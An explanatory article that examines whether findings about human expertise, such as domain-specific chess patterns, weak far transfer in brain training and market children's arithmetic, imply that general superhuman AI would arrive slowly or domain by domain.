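# Human expertise, skill transfer and the limits of general superhuman AI

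## What is the argument from human expertise against general superintelligence?

The argument from human expertise is that a single artificial intelligence (AI) system far better than people at nearly everything is unlikely, or would come slowly and piece by piece. Psychologists have found that people who become outstanding at something usually do so in one field, after years of practice in it, and that the skill helps them little in other fields. Becoming good at chess, for example, does not teach someone surgery. Some writers infer that AI systems will face similar constraints.

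In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala points out that people should prepare very differently for an AI that could take control of the world before anyone can react than for one whose abilities grow gradually over decades. A precise theory of how machines acquire abilities would be the ideal guide to which is more likely, but AI research had not produced one, so Sotala turned to psychological research on human experts.

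### Terms and measures

A *domain* is a field of activity with its own knowledge and typical problems, such as chess, cardiology, contract law or baking bread. *Expertise* is reliably superior performance on the typical tasks of a domain. For example, an expert baker's bread comes out well every morning, so baking one perfect loaf is not enough to make someone an expert. Researchers often have to use a looser test. Mathematics has nothing comparable to chess ratings, so Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, counted people as experts if they held at least a bachelor's degree in mathematics and were still studying it or working in it at a university.

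*Near transfer* is improvement on tasks closely similar to the one a person trained on. For example, knowing how to use a Samsung phone helps with an iPhone, and anyone who can cook spaghetti Bolognese has a head start on chicken pasta (Sala and Gobet, 2017, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*). *Far transfer* is improvement on tasks that share little visible content with the trained one, as when someone studies algebra and gets better at Chinese (Gobet and Sala, 2022, *Cognitive Training*). Some cases fall in between. A neurosurgeon working on a problem from children's medicine is still doing medicine, and *No level up!*, a paper on video-game players, classes this as near transfer. But the studies it reviews suggest that specialists lose some of their advantage even there, because they have to use general problem-solving where they lack specific knowledge.

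A *performance ceiling* is a level that more practice, computing power or ability does not raise much. Someone who has driven to work for twenty years probably parks no better than after five. *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?*, an essay on skill plateaus, describes a general pattern in which performance stops improving fairly soon and thousands more hours do not reliably help. For example, famous composers are more likely to have written their best piece in their twenties than in their forties, though ageing could explain this as easily as a limit on what practice can do. Some apparent ceilings are only plateaus. A two-finger typist may stay at the same speed for years and then double it after learning to touch-type. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a psychology article, recommends that researchers distinguish these "spurious limits" from real ones, because the ways of overcoming them differ.

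*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a game with none, since people can already play it perfectly. Choosing lunch from a menu has very little headroom, while the board game Go has a lot.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and Sotala adopts this definition. A pocket calculator falls far short of it because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. A superintelligent system would be a much better cardiologist, contract lawyer, novelist and military planner than the best people in each of those jobs, and much better at nearly everything else that people use their minds for.

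One measure that comes up repeatedly in the evidence is the *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread). If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and a trained group averages 5 points more than an untrained one, the effect size is 0.5. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary and that a small effect, such as a small reduction in suicides, can matter a great deal.

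An *Elo rating* measures playing strength in chess and other games. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half; FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the world chess federation, gives this formula as a close approximation to its official tables. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Ratings compare players only with one another, so a high rating shows how far a program is above people and leaves open how far it is from perfect play.

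### The argument step by step

In its full form the argument runs as follows:

1. Human skill is domain-specific. What makes someone an expert is mostly knowledge and habits that belong to one domain.
2. Skill does not transfer far. Training in one domain does little for performance in a distant one.
3. Performers reach ceilings. After a certain point, more practice or more ability adds little.
4. AI systems will resemble people in these respects.
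5. So superhuman ability across virtually all domains is unlikely, or developers will have to win it one domain at a time.

The argument assumes that experts' abilities are specific to their domain. Meier and colleagues compared 115 mathematicians with 109 people of similar age and education from subjects such as history and law. The mathematicians were more creative on mathematical problems, but not at thinking of unusual uses for a tin can or turning empty circles into drawings. Two three-minute tasks are a limited measure of general creativity, but the result is what we would expect if the premise is true.

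The claim that training does not transfer does not follow from domain-specificity, because training in one domain could build up abilities that help in another. Running, for example, builds up the lungs, which helps a swimmer. Sala and Gobet report that some researchers have proposed that chess might similarly build up memory and concentration, which would then help with schoolwork. Comparing chess players with other people cannot show whether this happens, because people with good memories may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. Experiments that assign people to training can, and meta-analyses of these experiments find a far-transfer effect of about zero.

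The argument applies findings from human psychology to AI by assuming that AI will resemble people, which no experiment on people can establish. David Hugh-Jones makes the clearest recent case for this assumption in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (17 October 2025), on the blog Wyclif's Dust. He first concedes that neural networks, the software behind current AI, seem able to do anything a human can do, and that whenever someone has named a task they supposedly cannot do, a later version has done it. He argues that they are limited by training.

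Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The internet contains writing about law, medicine, plumbing and much else, so the same training improved models in many fields at once. Hugh-Jones thinks this gave a misleading picture of future progress. Further gains depend on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for success. In late 2025 Hugh-Jones estimated that reinforcement learning made up 1% or less of training, because tasks with right and wrong answers are much scarcer than text and cost more to produce. These tasks are also specific to a field. Information about plumbing and actuarial science can both be written down, but practising to be a plumber is quite unlike practising to be an actuary.

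The philosopher Michael Polanyi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which shows only in practice. Most jobs need both. Hugh-Jones says nobody knows much about how tacit knowledge carries over, such as whether the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help a machine become a good doctor, or whether those of a town planner in Leeds would be enough in Bristol. But people spend years specialising and do not easily move their skills between domains, Hugh-Jones argues, "so we should probably expect the same for AI." Progress would then be a "slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one."

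The essay does not rely on performance ceilings, and it allows that an AI might be superhuman in its basic cognitive abilities. This does not undermine the argument, because even a very clever person who changes jobs has to spend a long time learning the new one. Hugh-Jones therefore distinguishes "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a system that reasons and learns as well as a human, from "economic AGI", a system that does every job as well as a human. The first could exist for some time before the second.

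How widely people think human skills transfer tends to shape what they expect of AI. Many think skills transfer widely. *There are only four skills*, an online essay, sorts all work into design, technical, management and physical skills. Part of its evidence is that people with legal or humanities backgrounds gave surprisingly good advice on software interface design. Another observer might conclude that these people were simply clever, or that the essayist works with an unusual crowd. Someone who believes in wide transfer will expect a model trained hard on programming to improve at law and strategy too, whereas someone who credits practice in each field will expect it to improve at little besides programming.

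### Limits on breadth, height and speed

The argument's conclusion could be a limit on breadth, height or speed, and writers often conflate the three. A limit on *breadth* would mean that any one system masters only a few domains at once, so it might be the best cardiologist in the world but a mediocre contract lawyer. A limit on *height* would mean that there is little room to improve on the best people, so even a system with every skill would not be dramatically better than a good team of human specialists. A limit on *speed* would mean that broad and very high ability is possible but each domain takes a long time. "One domain at a time" is a claim about speed, because if developers add domains one by one and the system keeps what it has learned, it eventually becomes broad.

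The evidence on domain-specificity and transfer bears mainly on breadth, as does evidence on whether training an AI model for one task makes it better or worse at others. Some well-known sceptics, including the writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, take a different approach to breadth and question whether human intelligence is itself general. None of this bears on height, since a program that had learned only chess could still play it far better than any person.

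How far AI could surpass people depends on how much better than human performance it is possible to do. The ceilings of individual people are weak evidence of this, because a typist who has stopped improving may have reached the limit of ten fingers or of a bad technique, and neither is the limit of how fast text can appear on a page. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues for a low ceiling by looking at what limits people in different tasks. In his view, the limits are computational in chess, intrinsic to the task in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess", which would mean that extra computing power gives AI a large lead over people only in unusual cases. Timothy B. Lee takes a similar view in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Chess featured prominently in Bostrom's book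 on superintelligence, and Lee objects that the world is not a giant chess game. AI Impacts grants that people are close to the best possible performance on some tasks but knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limits of intelligence as such.

How quickly an AI could learn many domains depends partly on transfer, because a learner who carries nothing over has to learn each new domain from scratch. It also depends on how long each domain takes to learn and how many a developer can train for at the same time, which experiments on transfer don't measure. Suppose there were 500 occupations, each took a year to learn, and learning one didn't help with any other. Learning them one after another would take 500 years, but a developer who could train for all of them at the same time would need only one year.

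Feedback also affects how quickly people develop expertise. Sotala cites psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stock brokers perform badly. Weather forecasters repeatedly face the same kind of task and soon learn whether they were right. In fields without such feedback, people with long experience may be little better than novices.

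In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applies a similar idea to the speed of AI progress, mostly using evidence from AI models. Reed disputes the forecast that once AI automates AI research, superhuman ability in everything else will follow quickly. Getting good at most things takes practice, Reed argues, and AI companies have little for their models to practise on outside programming. For most tasks, the internet has commentary and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the task. Training on it is like training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency, which means needing less experience to reach a given level, does not help where the relevant experience is missing altogether.

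Reed also does not expect simulation to supply the missing data. A system cannot grade its own attempts at work it does not yet understand, and some data, such as what customers will prefer, does not exist until real customers choose. Companies would therefore have to put their models to work throughout the economy and learn from the results. Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess and says that superintelligence is possible, but doubts that it could emerge quickly from inside a data centre.

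Sotala also starts from research on human experts and accepts that there are real limits to prediction, but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence and that nobody can rule out this happening in a relatively brief time.

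## Why is human expertise mostly confined to one domain?

Psychologists' main explanation is that much of an expert's skill consists of recognizing a very large number of patterns and knowing how to respond to them. Someone who knows tens of thousands of chess patterns can take in a chessboard at a glance, but those patterns don't help them read an X-ray. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because ratings measure players' skill precisely and researchers can easily rearrange a chessboard.

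### How chess masters remember positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players chose their moves. He found that masters quickly thought of good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. There was no large difference in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered, though if anything, masters considered slightly fewer.

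De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed chess players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces correctly, and players below master level did much worse.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated an earlier test of how well players can reconstruct a chess position from memory, using a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage disappeared, so it did not come simply from a good memory.

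The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of de Groot's results, probably because some of the positions came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that some of them looked "unreasonable". On nine calmer positions from master games, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. The master recognised four of these nine games, but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%). This suggests that the master's advantage comes from knowing the parts of a position, whether or not the whole game is familiar.

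Chase and Simon called these parts *chunks*, meaning groups of items that a person remembers as one unit. For example, most people can remember the letters F-R-I-D-A-Y more easily than six random letters, because they only have to remember one word. Short-term memory, which holds what someone is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items, but a familiar chunk takes up one place however many items it contains. A chess master who remembers 20 pieces and has room for five chunks must be storing about four pieces in each.

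To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and measured the time between placements. Players put pieces down in quick bursts, with pauses of more than two seconds in between. Pieces within a burst were usually related, for example by standing side by side or by one defending the other, while pieces on either side of a long pause were related much less often. Most of the master's chunks were ordinary arrangements, such as a row of pawns or a castled king behind its pawns.

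Chase and Simon expected the master to recall the same number of chunks as the other players, but bigger ones. The master's chunks were bigger at first, but the master also recalled more of them, about 8 per position compared with 5 or 6. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might somehow be grouping chunks together, or working out where some of the pieces ought to be.

### Templates and mirror images

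Later experiments made the grouping idea more plausible. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players several boards in a row for five seconds each. With practice, one master learned to reproduce as many as nine boards, placing up to 160 pieces correctly, far more than a short-term memory with room for about seven small chunks could hold.

Gobet and Simon proposed that strong players also have *templates*, which are large chunks with a fixed core and slots where the player can quickly add details. The core has about a dozen pieces, typical of the positions that a common opening leads to. A master who recognises the opening only has to remember what is unusual about this particular game. Gobet and Simon think that a template may take hours to learn and that masters know several thousand.

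These patterns are very specific. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested how well 25 players recalled real positions, some of them flipped from left to right. Flipping a board keeps every attack and defence intact and almost never changes who is winning. Yet masters' scores fell from 77% to 63%, and weaker players' scores fell too, which should not have happened if players remembered general ideas such as "the bishop is attacking the knight". A computer program that stored each pattern with its exact squares showed a similar drop.

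This supports the common estimate that masters know about 50,000 patterns, roughly as many as the words an educated adult knows. If a pattern worked anywhere on the board, masters would need far fewer. In the computer program, each doubling of the number of patterns improved recall by about the same amount, so going from 20,000 to 40,000 helped only as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If the same is true of people, each further improvement requires learning more patterns than the last.

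Chess masters remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks often say they have no advantage at all. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's. A player rated 400 Elo points higher remembers about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one.

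We would expect experts to have this small advantage on random boards if they rely on chunks. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by accident, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. The advantage is harder to explain if experts mainly remember the overall plan of a position, because a random board has no plan. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same advantage in other fields, including music and programming. Experts remembered scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it fell to 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies.

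### A runner who learned to memorise digits

Chess researchers usually study experts who have already practiced for years. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon followed a skill from the beginning. Their subject, S.F., was an undergraduate with an ordinary memory. For about an hour a day, several days a week, S.F. listened to random digits at a rate of one per second and repeated them back. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. S.F.'s span rose from a normal 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice over a year and a half.

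S.F. was a keen runner who knew many race times and used them to make digits meaningful. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Digits that made no sense as a time could become an age or a date, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man, and 1944 became a year near the end of the Second World War. S.F. then learned to arrange these groups of digits into larger ones, and could go through them in order when repeating the list.

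When the researchers replaced the digits with letters, which S.F. could not turn into race times, S.F.'s span dropped to about six. If practice strengthened memory in general, S.F. should have become better at letters too. S.F. also did badly on lists of digits designed not to work as race times. S.F.'s groups of digits stayed at three or four digits throughout, which suggests that S.F.'s short-term memory was no larger than before.

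This case involves only one person, and most people do not know enough race times to copy the method. But a second runner later learned it, and the case shows that someone can become extraordinary at one task without improving at another that looks almost the same.

### Experts just outside their domain

Radiologists spend their careers looking for small, faint things in complicated images, but knowing what a tumour looks like on an X-ray does not help them find hidden targets in other kinds of pictures. Nodine and Krupinski (1998), in *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, tracked the eyes of radiologists and other people as they searched two puzzle pictures for hidden targets. One picture came from the *Where's Waldo?* children's books, in which readers look for one character in a crowd. The radiologists were no better than the other people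 at finding the targets, and on average they were slower.

Doctors from different specialties have more in common, because they all went to medical school. The philosopher Daniel Kilov writes in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a paper about what general AI might look like, that neurologists perform poorly on heart cases. That may be true compared with heart specialists, but in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (2000), neurologists diagnosed two heart cases and two lung cases faster and more accurately than medical students, including those in their sixth year.

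*The robustness of medical expertise* (Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2002) found that heart and lung specialists were faster and more accurate in their own specialty than in each other's. But how much of a case they remembered and how they explained the symptoms did not differ significantly, so they did not seem to think completely differently outside their specialty.

Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) offer an explanation of why doctors can still cope outside their specialty. An experienced doctor usually recognises an illness without reasoning through the underlying biology. But the doctor still has the biological knowledge learned earlier and can go back to it when nothing familiar comes to mind, which is slower than recognising the illness but much better than guessing.

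Kilov describes a 2007 study of surgeons using a virtual-reality simulator for keyhole surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts using a camera. Previous experience with the simulator predicted how well they did on it, but years of practice and the number of real operations did not. Kilov takes this as evidence that surgical skill is extremely specific. It could also mean that the simulator was not much like surgery, and another study that Kilov cites found that simulator scores were a poor guide to performance with real patients. The radiologists and doctors are therefore better evidence than the surgeons.

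### When expertise gets in the way

Familiar patterns can also lead experts to the wrong answer. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 specialists from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They tended to interpret cases from outside their specialty as belonging to it. A heart specialist who is used to chest pain that comes from the heart may look for a heart problem in someone whose pain comes from the stomach.

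Experts can struggle even within their own domain when its rules change. Kilov reports that when researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt. In normal bridge, whoever wins a round plays the first card of the next one. If the loser started instead, a beginner would have one more rule to remember, but an expert would have to rethink years of habits about when a round is worth winning. Kilov also cites a study in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Experts who find it harder to adapt don't necessarily end up worse than beginners, because their performance can drop further and still be better.

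Chess players sometimes miss a good move because a familiar one comes to mind first, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect. In the experiments that Kilov describes, players solved four puzzles using the same idea, then got a fifth where that idea still worked but another was better. Experts reused the familiar idea, while less experienced players found the better one.

People do not necessarily become more rigid as they become more expert. In *Inflexibility of Experts: Reality or Myth?* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution blocked experts from finding the better one, and they performed like much weaker players, but the very best players were the least affected. Perhaps they know so many patterns that the better solution is familiar to them too, or perhaps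 they check their first idea more carefully.

Kilov argues that people need such specialised knowledge because fewer responses are good enough as the standard rises, and knowing which ones they are takes more detailed knowledge. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top chess player, could beat an amateur with any opening, but must choose much more precisely against another grandmaster. Kilov compares specialised knowledge to a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife but is useless for nearly everything else.

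### What should carry over, and what about general principles?

If expertise is mostly a store of patterns, it should carry over to a new task only when the two tasks share patterns. Someone who speaks Spanish will find Italian easier than Hungarian because many Italian words resemble Spanish ones. On a heart case, a neurologist should do better than a student but worse than a cardiologist, and this fits the medical studies.

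People can be experts in more than one domain. A surgeon who takes up chess does not have to forget any surgery, but Chase and Simon thought that becoming a chess master took about ten years of intense practice. On this explanation, the main obstacle to becoming an expert in many domains is the time it takes to learn them.

Experts may have some more general advantages. In *Checking the academic selection argument*, Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) combined the available studies and found that chess players did better than other people on tests of abilities related to intelligence. Gobet and Simon had written in 1996 that chess players were no better than others at mental tasks unrelated to chess. Even if chess players score higher only because clever people are more likely to take up chess, they differ from other people in more than their store of chess patterns.

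Experts also use general principles, which the chunk explanation can make us overlook. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook physics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those involving a ramp. The PhD students grouped them by the physical law needed to solve them, so a problem about a ramp could go with one about a spring if both depended on conservation of energy.

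Something similar may happen in chess, where David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that familiar arrangements of pieces cannot fully explain masters' memory, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*. They think knowledge of strategy also helps, and the same strategy can suit two positions that look quite different. The mirror-image experiment is consistent with this, because players remembered flipped boards much better than random ones. Gobet and Simon accept that players may store general relationships between pieces as well as exact locations.

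Principles should carry over more widely than patterns tied to particular squares. Conservation of energy, for example, is useful for ramps, springs and engines. But recognising that a problem is about energy takes a lot of knowledge of physics. In experiments on analogy, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak also found that people often fail to notice when two problems from different fields have the same solution. Kilov accepts that some ideas cross between fields, such as the inverse square law, which describes both gravity and the force between electric charges. But Kilov thinks experts more often seem flexible because they have seen many different cases. A doctor who deals well with a strange set of symptoms may be reasoning from general principles, or may have had a similar patient before.

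## Does training in one field make people better at others?

Training in one field usually doesn't make people better at another unless the two have something in common. Many nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and geometry partly because teachers thought these subjects strengthened the mind, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. If the teachers were right, studying Latin should have made people better at law or business.

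Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one simple task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster at it. They also marked words containing other letters before and after this practice. They improved much less at this, which suggests that most of their gain with *e* and *s* did not come from sharper attention in general.

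The two psychologists concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the tasks share *identical elements*, such as the many similar words in Spanish and Italian. The chunk explanation of expertise predicts the same, with familiar patterns as the elements.

The theory doesn't specify what counts as an element. If only particular words and movements count, transfer should be very narrow. But if a general rule counts, such as "small samples are unreliable", someone could learn it in a statistics class and use it to judge a restaurant with only three reviews.

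### How far is far transfer?

Researchers also disagree about what counts as far transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) lists nine ways in which a new task can differ from the original training. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, how researchers measure improvement, and whether people have to realise for themselves that the skill applies. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since training, the purpose, whether other people are involved, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken.

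Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the studies differ in so many ways that they are not measuring the same thing. For example, a pupil who learns percentages at school and works out a discount in a shop a year later is still doing arithmetic, but the place, time and purpose are different. When a chess player takes a reasoning test in the same classroom an hour after a chess lesson, little has changed except the subject.

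### Knowing something and failing to use it

In their experiments on analogy, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined and will blow up under a large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive from all sides at once. Kilov reports that in one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the matching solution to the tumour problem when nobody told them the story was relevant, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection. In another, 35–43% found it. When the researchers told people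 to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave a complete or partial solution in another.

Pointing out an analogy does not always enable people to use it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to work out how many plants would fill a garden bed, then gave them a problem about arranging a marching band that needed the same mathematics. Even when told exactly which numbers corresponded, only 50–68% of the students succeeded. Kilov concludes that people need knowledge of the new subject both to notice the analogy and to apply it.

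Something similar can happen with whole university courses. Kilov describes a 1986 study in which graduates who had taken economics answered questions about everyday economic issues no better than graduates who had not.

### What happens when people train their minds

These experiments test whether people can reuse a particular idea. Supporters of chess lessons, music lessons and brain-training games hope these activities strengthen memory, attention or reasoning in general.

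In 2017, Sala and Gobet published three meta-analyses of experiments on children. Children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on tests of thinking skills and schoolwork than children who did not. The difference was 0.16 for music and 0.12 for *working-memory training*, in which people practise holding information in mind while using it. These effects are small to moderate, but would be worthwhile if they were real.

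The measured effect of chess lessons on reasoning depends a lot on what the comparison group does. Suppose children take a reasoning test, on which scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, before and after a term of chess lessons. They gain 4 points: 2 because they have seen this kind of test before, and 2 because they have had extra attention and expect to do well. Children in a *passive* control group, who do nothing special, gain only the first 2 points. Chess therefore appears to raise scores by 0.2 standard deviations, although it has taught the children nothing about reasoning. If the comparison group had taken an equally exciting drawing course, it would also have gained 4 points, and the measured effect would have been zero.

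Sala and Gobet found that music and working-memory training had smaller effects in studies with active control groups. The effect of music training was 0.25 in studies with passive control groups and 0.03 in those with active ones. For working-memory training, the effects were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it showed an effect of 0.10. But working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 with either kind of control group, so this near transfer does not seem to result from participants' expectations.

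*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) then combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. It added video games and exergames, which mix mental tasks with physical exercise, and included adults as well as children.

They also tried to correct for publication bias. The typical study had only about 20 people in each group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175. Small studies often find large effects by luck, and researchers are more likely to publish those than studies that found nothing. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, this suggests that some disappointing small studies are missing, and statisticians can estimate the average with them included.

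| Studies included | Near transfer (working-memory training) | Far transfer (all programmes) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The final estimate of zero is less precise than it looks. Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero when their test found no clear sign of a positive effect, which makes an overall result of zero more likely. But some of the estimates they did not use were negative, and the average effect with active control groups was only 0.04 before any correction, so a different rule would not have changed the result much.

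The meta-analysis also partly answers Barnett and Ceci's objection to averaging. If music training worked and chess training did not, results would vary between programmes by more than chance. They did not, so the average is probably not hiding a programme that works well. However, the researchers tested people immediately after training and only on cognitive and academic tests, which leaves many of Barnett and Ceci's nine differences unexplored. Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", but they say that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the programmes and groups they examined.

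*Putting brain training to the test* (2010) reports a very large trial that supports the same conclusion. Adrian Owen and colleagues recruited viewers of a BBC science programme, and 11,430 people completed six weeks of online tasks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider mix of tasks similar to commercial brain-training games, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People got better at the tasks they practised, but the improvement did not carry over to other tests, even ones that drew on closely related abilities. Participants only had to train for ten minutes three times a week, so the trial provides little evidence about more intensive practice.

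### Are active control groups fair?

Jacky Au and colleagues (2020) also combined many studies, but found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed far transfer with near transfer, where they find little or no placebo effect. They estimate that placebo effects add at most 0.15–0.20 to the apparent far-transfer effect of working-memory training, and they find none in video-game training.

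Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. One laboratory in Padua repeatedly reported medium to large benefits from a working-memory programme for older adults. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, a task unlikely to make them expect their memory to improve. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

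An active control group can also make training look worse than it is. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed Sala and Gobet's later meta-analysis of music lessons. In some of the studies, the control children had practised the skill that the researchers then tested. For example, the control group had lessons on the sounds in words while the other group learned music, and then both groups took a test on the sounds in words. If both groups do equally well, music may have helped just as much as direct practice.

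Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons and found an average effect of 0.21 for music. After they also removed a few unusual results and the studies that had not tested the children beforehand, the average was 0.23. They compare this with a published estimate of 0.29 for homework, and argue that music, like homework, is of interest because it costs little to provide.

This average still includes studies with passive control groups, so placebo effects could account for part of it. Bigand and Tillmann found no statistically significant difference between these studies and those with active control groups, but that does not rule one out. The estimates also depend on which effects researchers include. For one music experiment, another researcher included six effects ranging from 0.37 to 0.78, while Sala and Gobet included a single effect of 0.19. Music training might have a small general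 benefit, but even the more favourable estimates are well below the near-transfer effect of working-memory training on children's memory.

### Children who can calculate in only one place

Arithmetic is a harder case for the view that skills transfer, because the same operations work everywhere. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) studied Indian children who sell goods in markets. In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual amounts from 201 children. They might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees per kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees per kilogram, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. On each of three purchases, at least 95% of the children got the total right by their second try, mostly without writing anything down.

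The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children ordinary school problems. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on paper, although most had stayed in school long enough to learn how. The market sums involved more steps, so the school problems were not simply harder.

The children did gradually worse as problems became less like their work. In Delhi, 96% could work out the total for an imaginary sale of their own goods at the usual price, and 88% could when the price changed. This fell to 69% when the researchers added a second item, and to 61% when both items were also priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared elements, although the later problems also required them to remember more.

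Delhi schoolchildren who did not work in markets had the opposite difficulty. 56% of them solved the written division problem, compared with 15% of the market children. But in a later test, the researchers asked children to work out, without paper, how much money a boy has left after buying two vegetables. Only 1% of the schoolchildren got it right on their first try, compared with 36% of the market children.

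The market children often used shortcuts, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. Some schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them up. With paper and as much time as they liked, the schoolchildren answered 96% of imaginary market problems correctly. So their school arithmetic did transfer to shopping, but it was too slow to be much use in a real market.

The researchers did not assign children to markets or schools, and the schoolchildren in Delhi were on average a year ahead in their education, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But differences between the groups cannot explain why the same market child could handle a complicated sale but not a school problem. The researchers also checked whether stress was the cause. Encouragement made the market children less stressed but did not clearly improve their answers.

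The researchers also suggested that the market children think of a school problem as a sale, or that they round the numbers, but neither hint made a significant difference. In the tumour experiments, people who had failed to use an idea could usually use it once someone pointed it out. The market children seem to have had a different problem, perhaps because their skill depended on prices and goods, or because they resorted to school methods they had never properly learned.

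### When learning does spread

The largest trial of mental training in older people had more encouraging results than most. ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) assigned about 2,800 Americans aged 65 or over to no training or to about ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of visual attention. Ten years later, George Rebok and colleagues found that the reasoning and speed groups were still better than the untrained group at the abilities they had practised. All three trained groups reported less difficulty with everyday tasks such as handling money, but they did no better when tested on them. The untrained group was given no alternative activity, so people's expectations could have affected what they reported.

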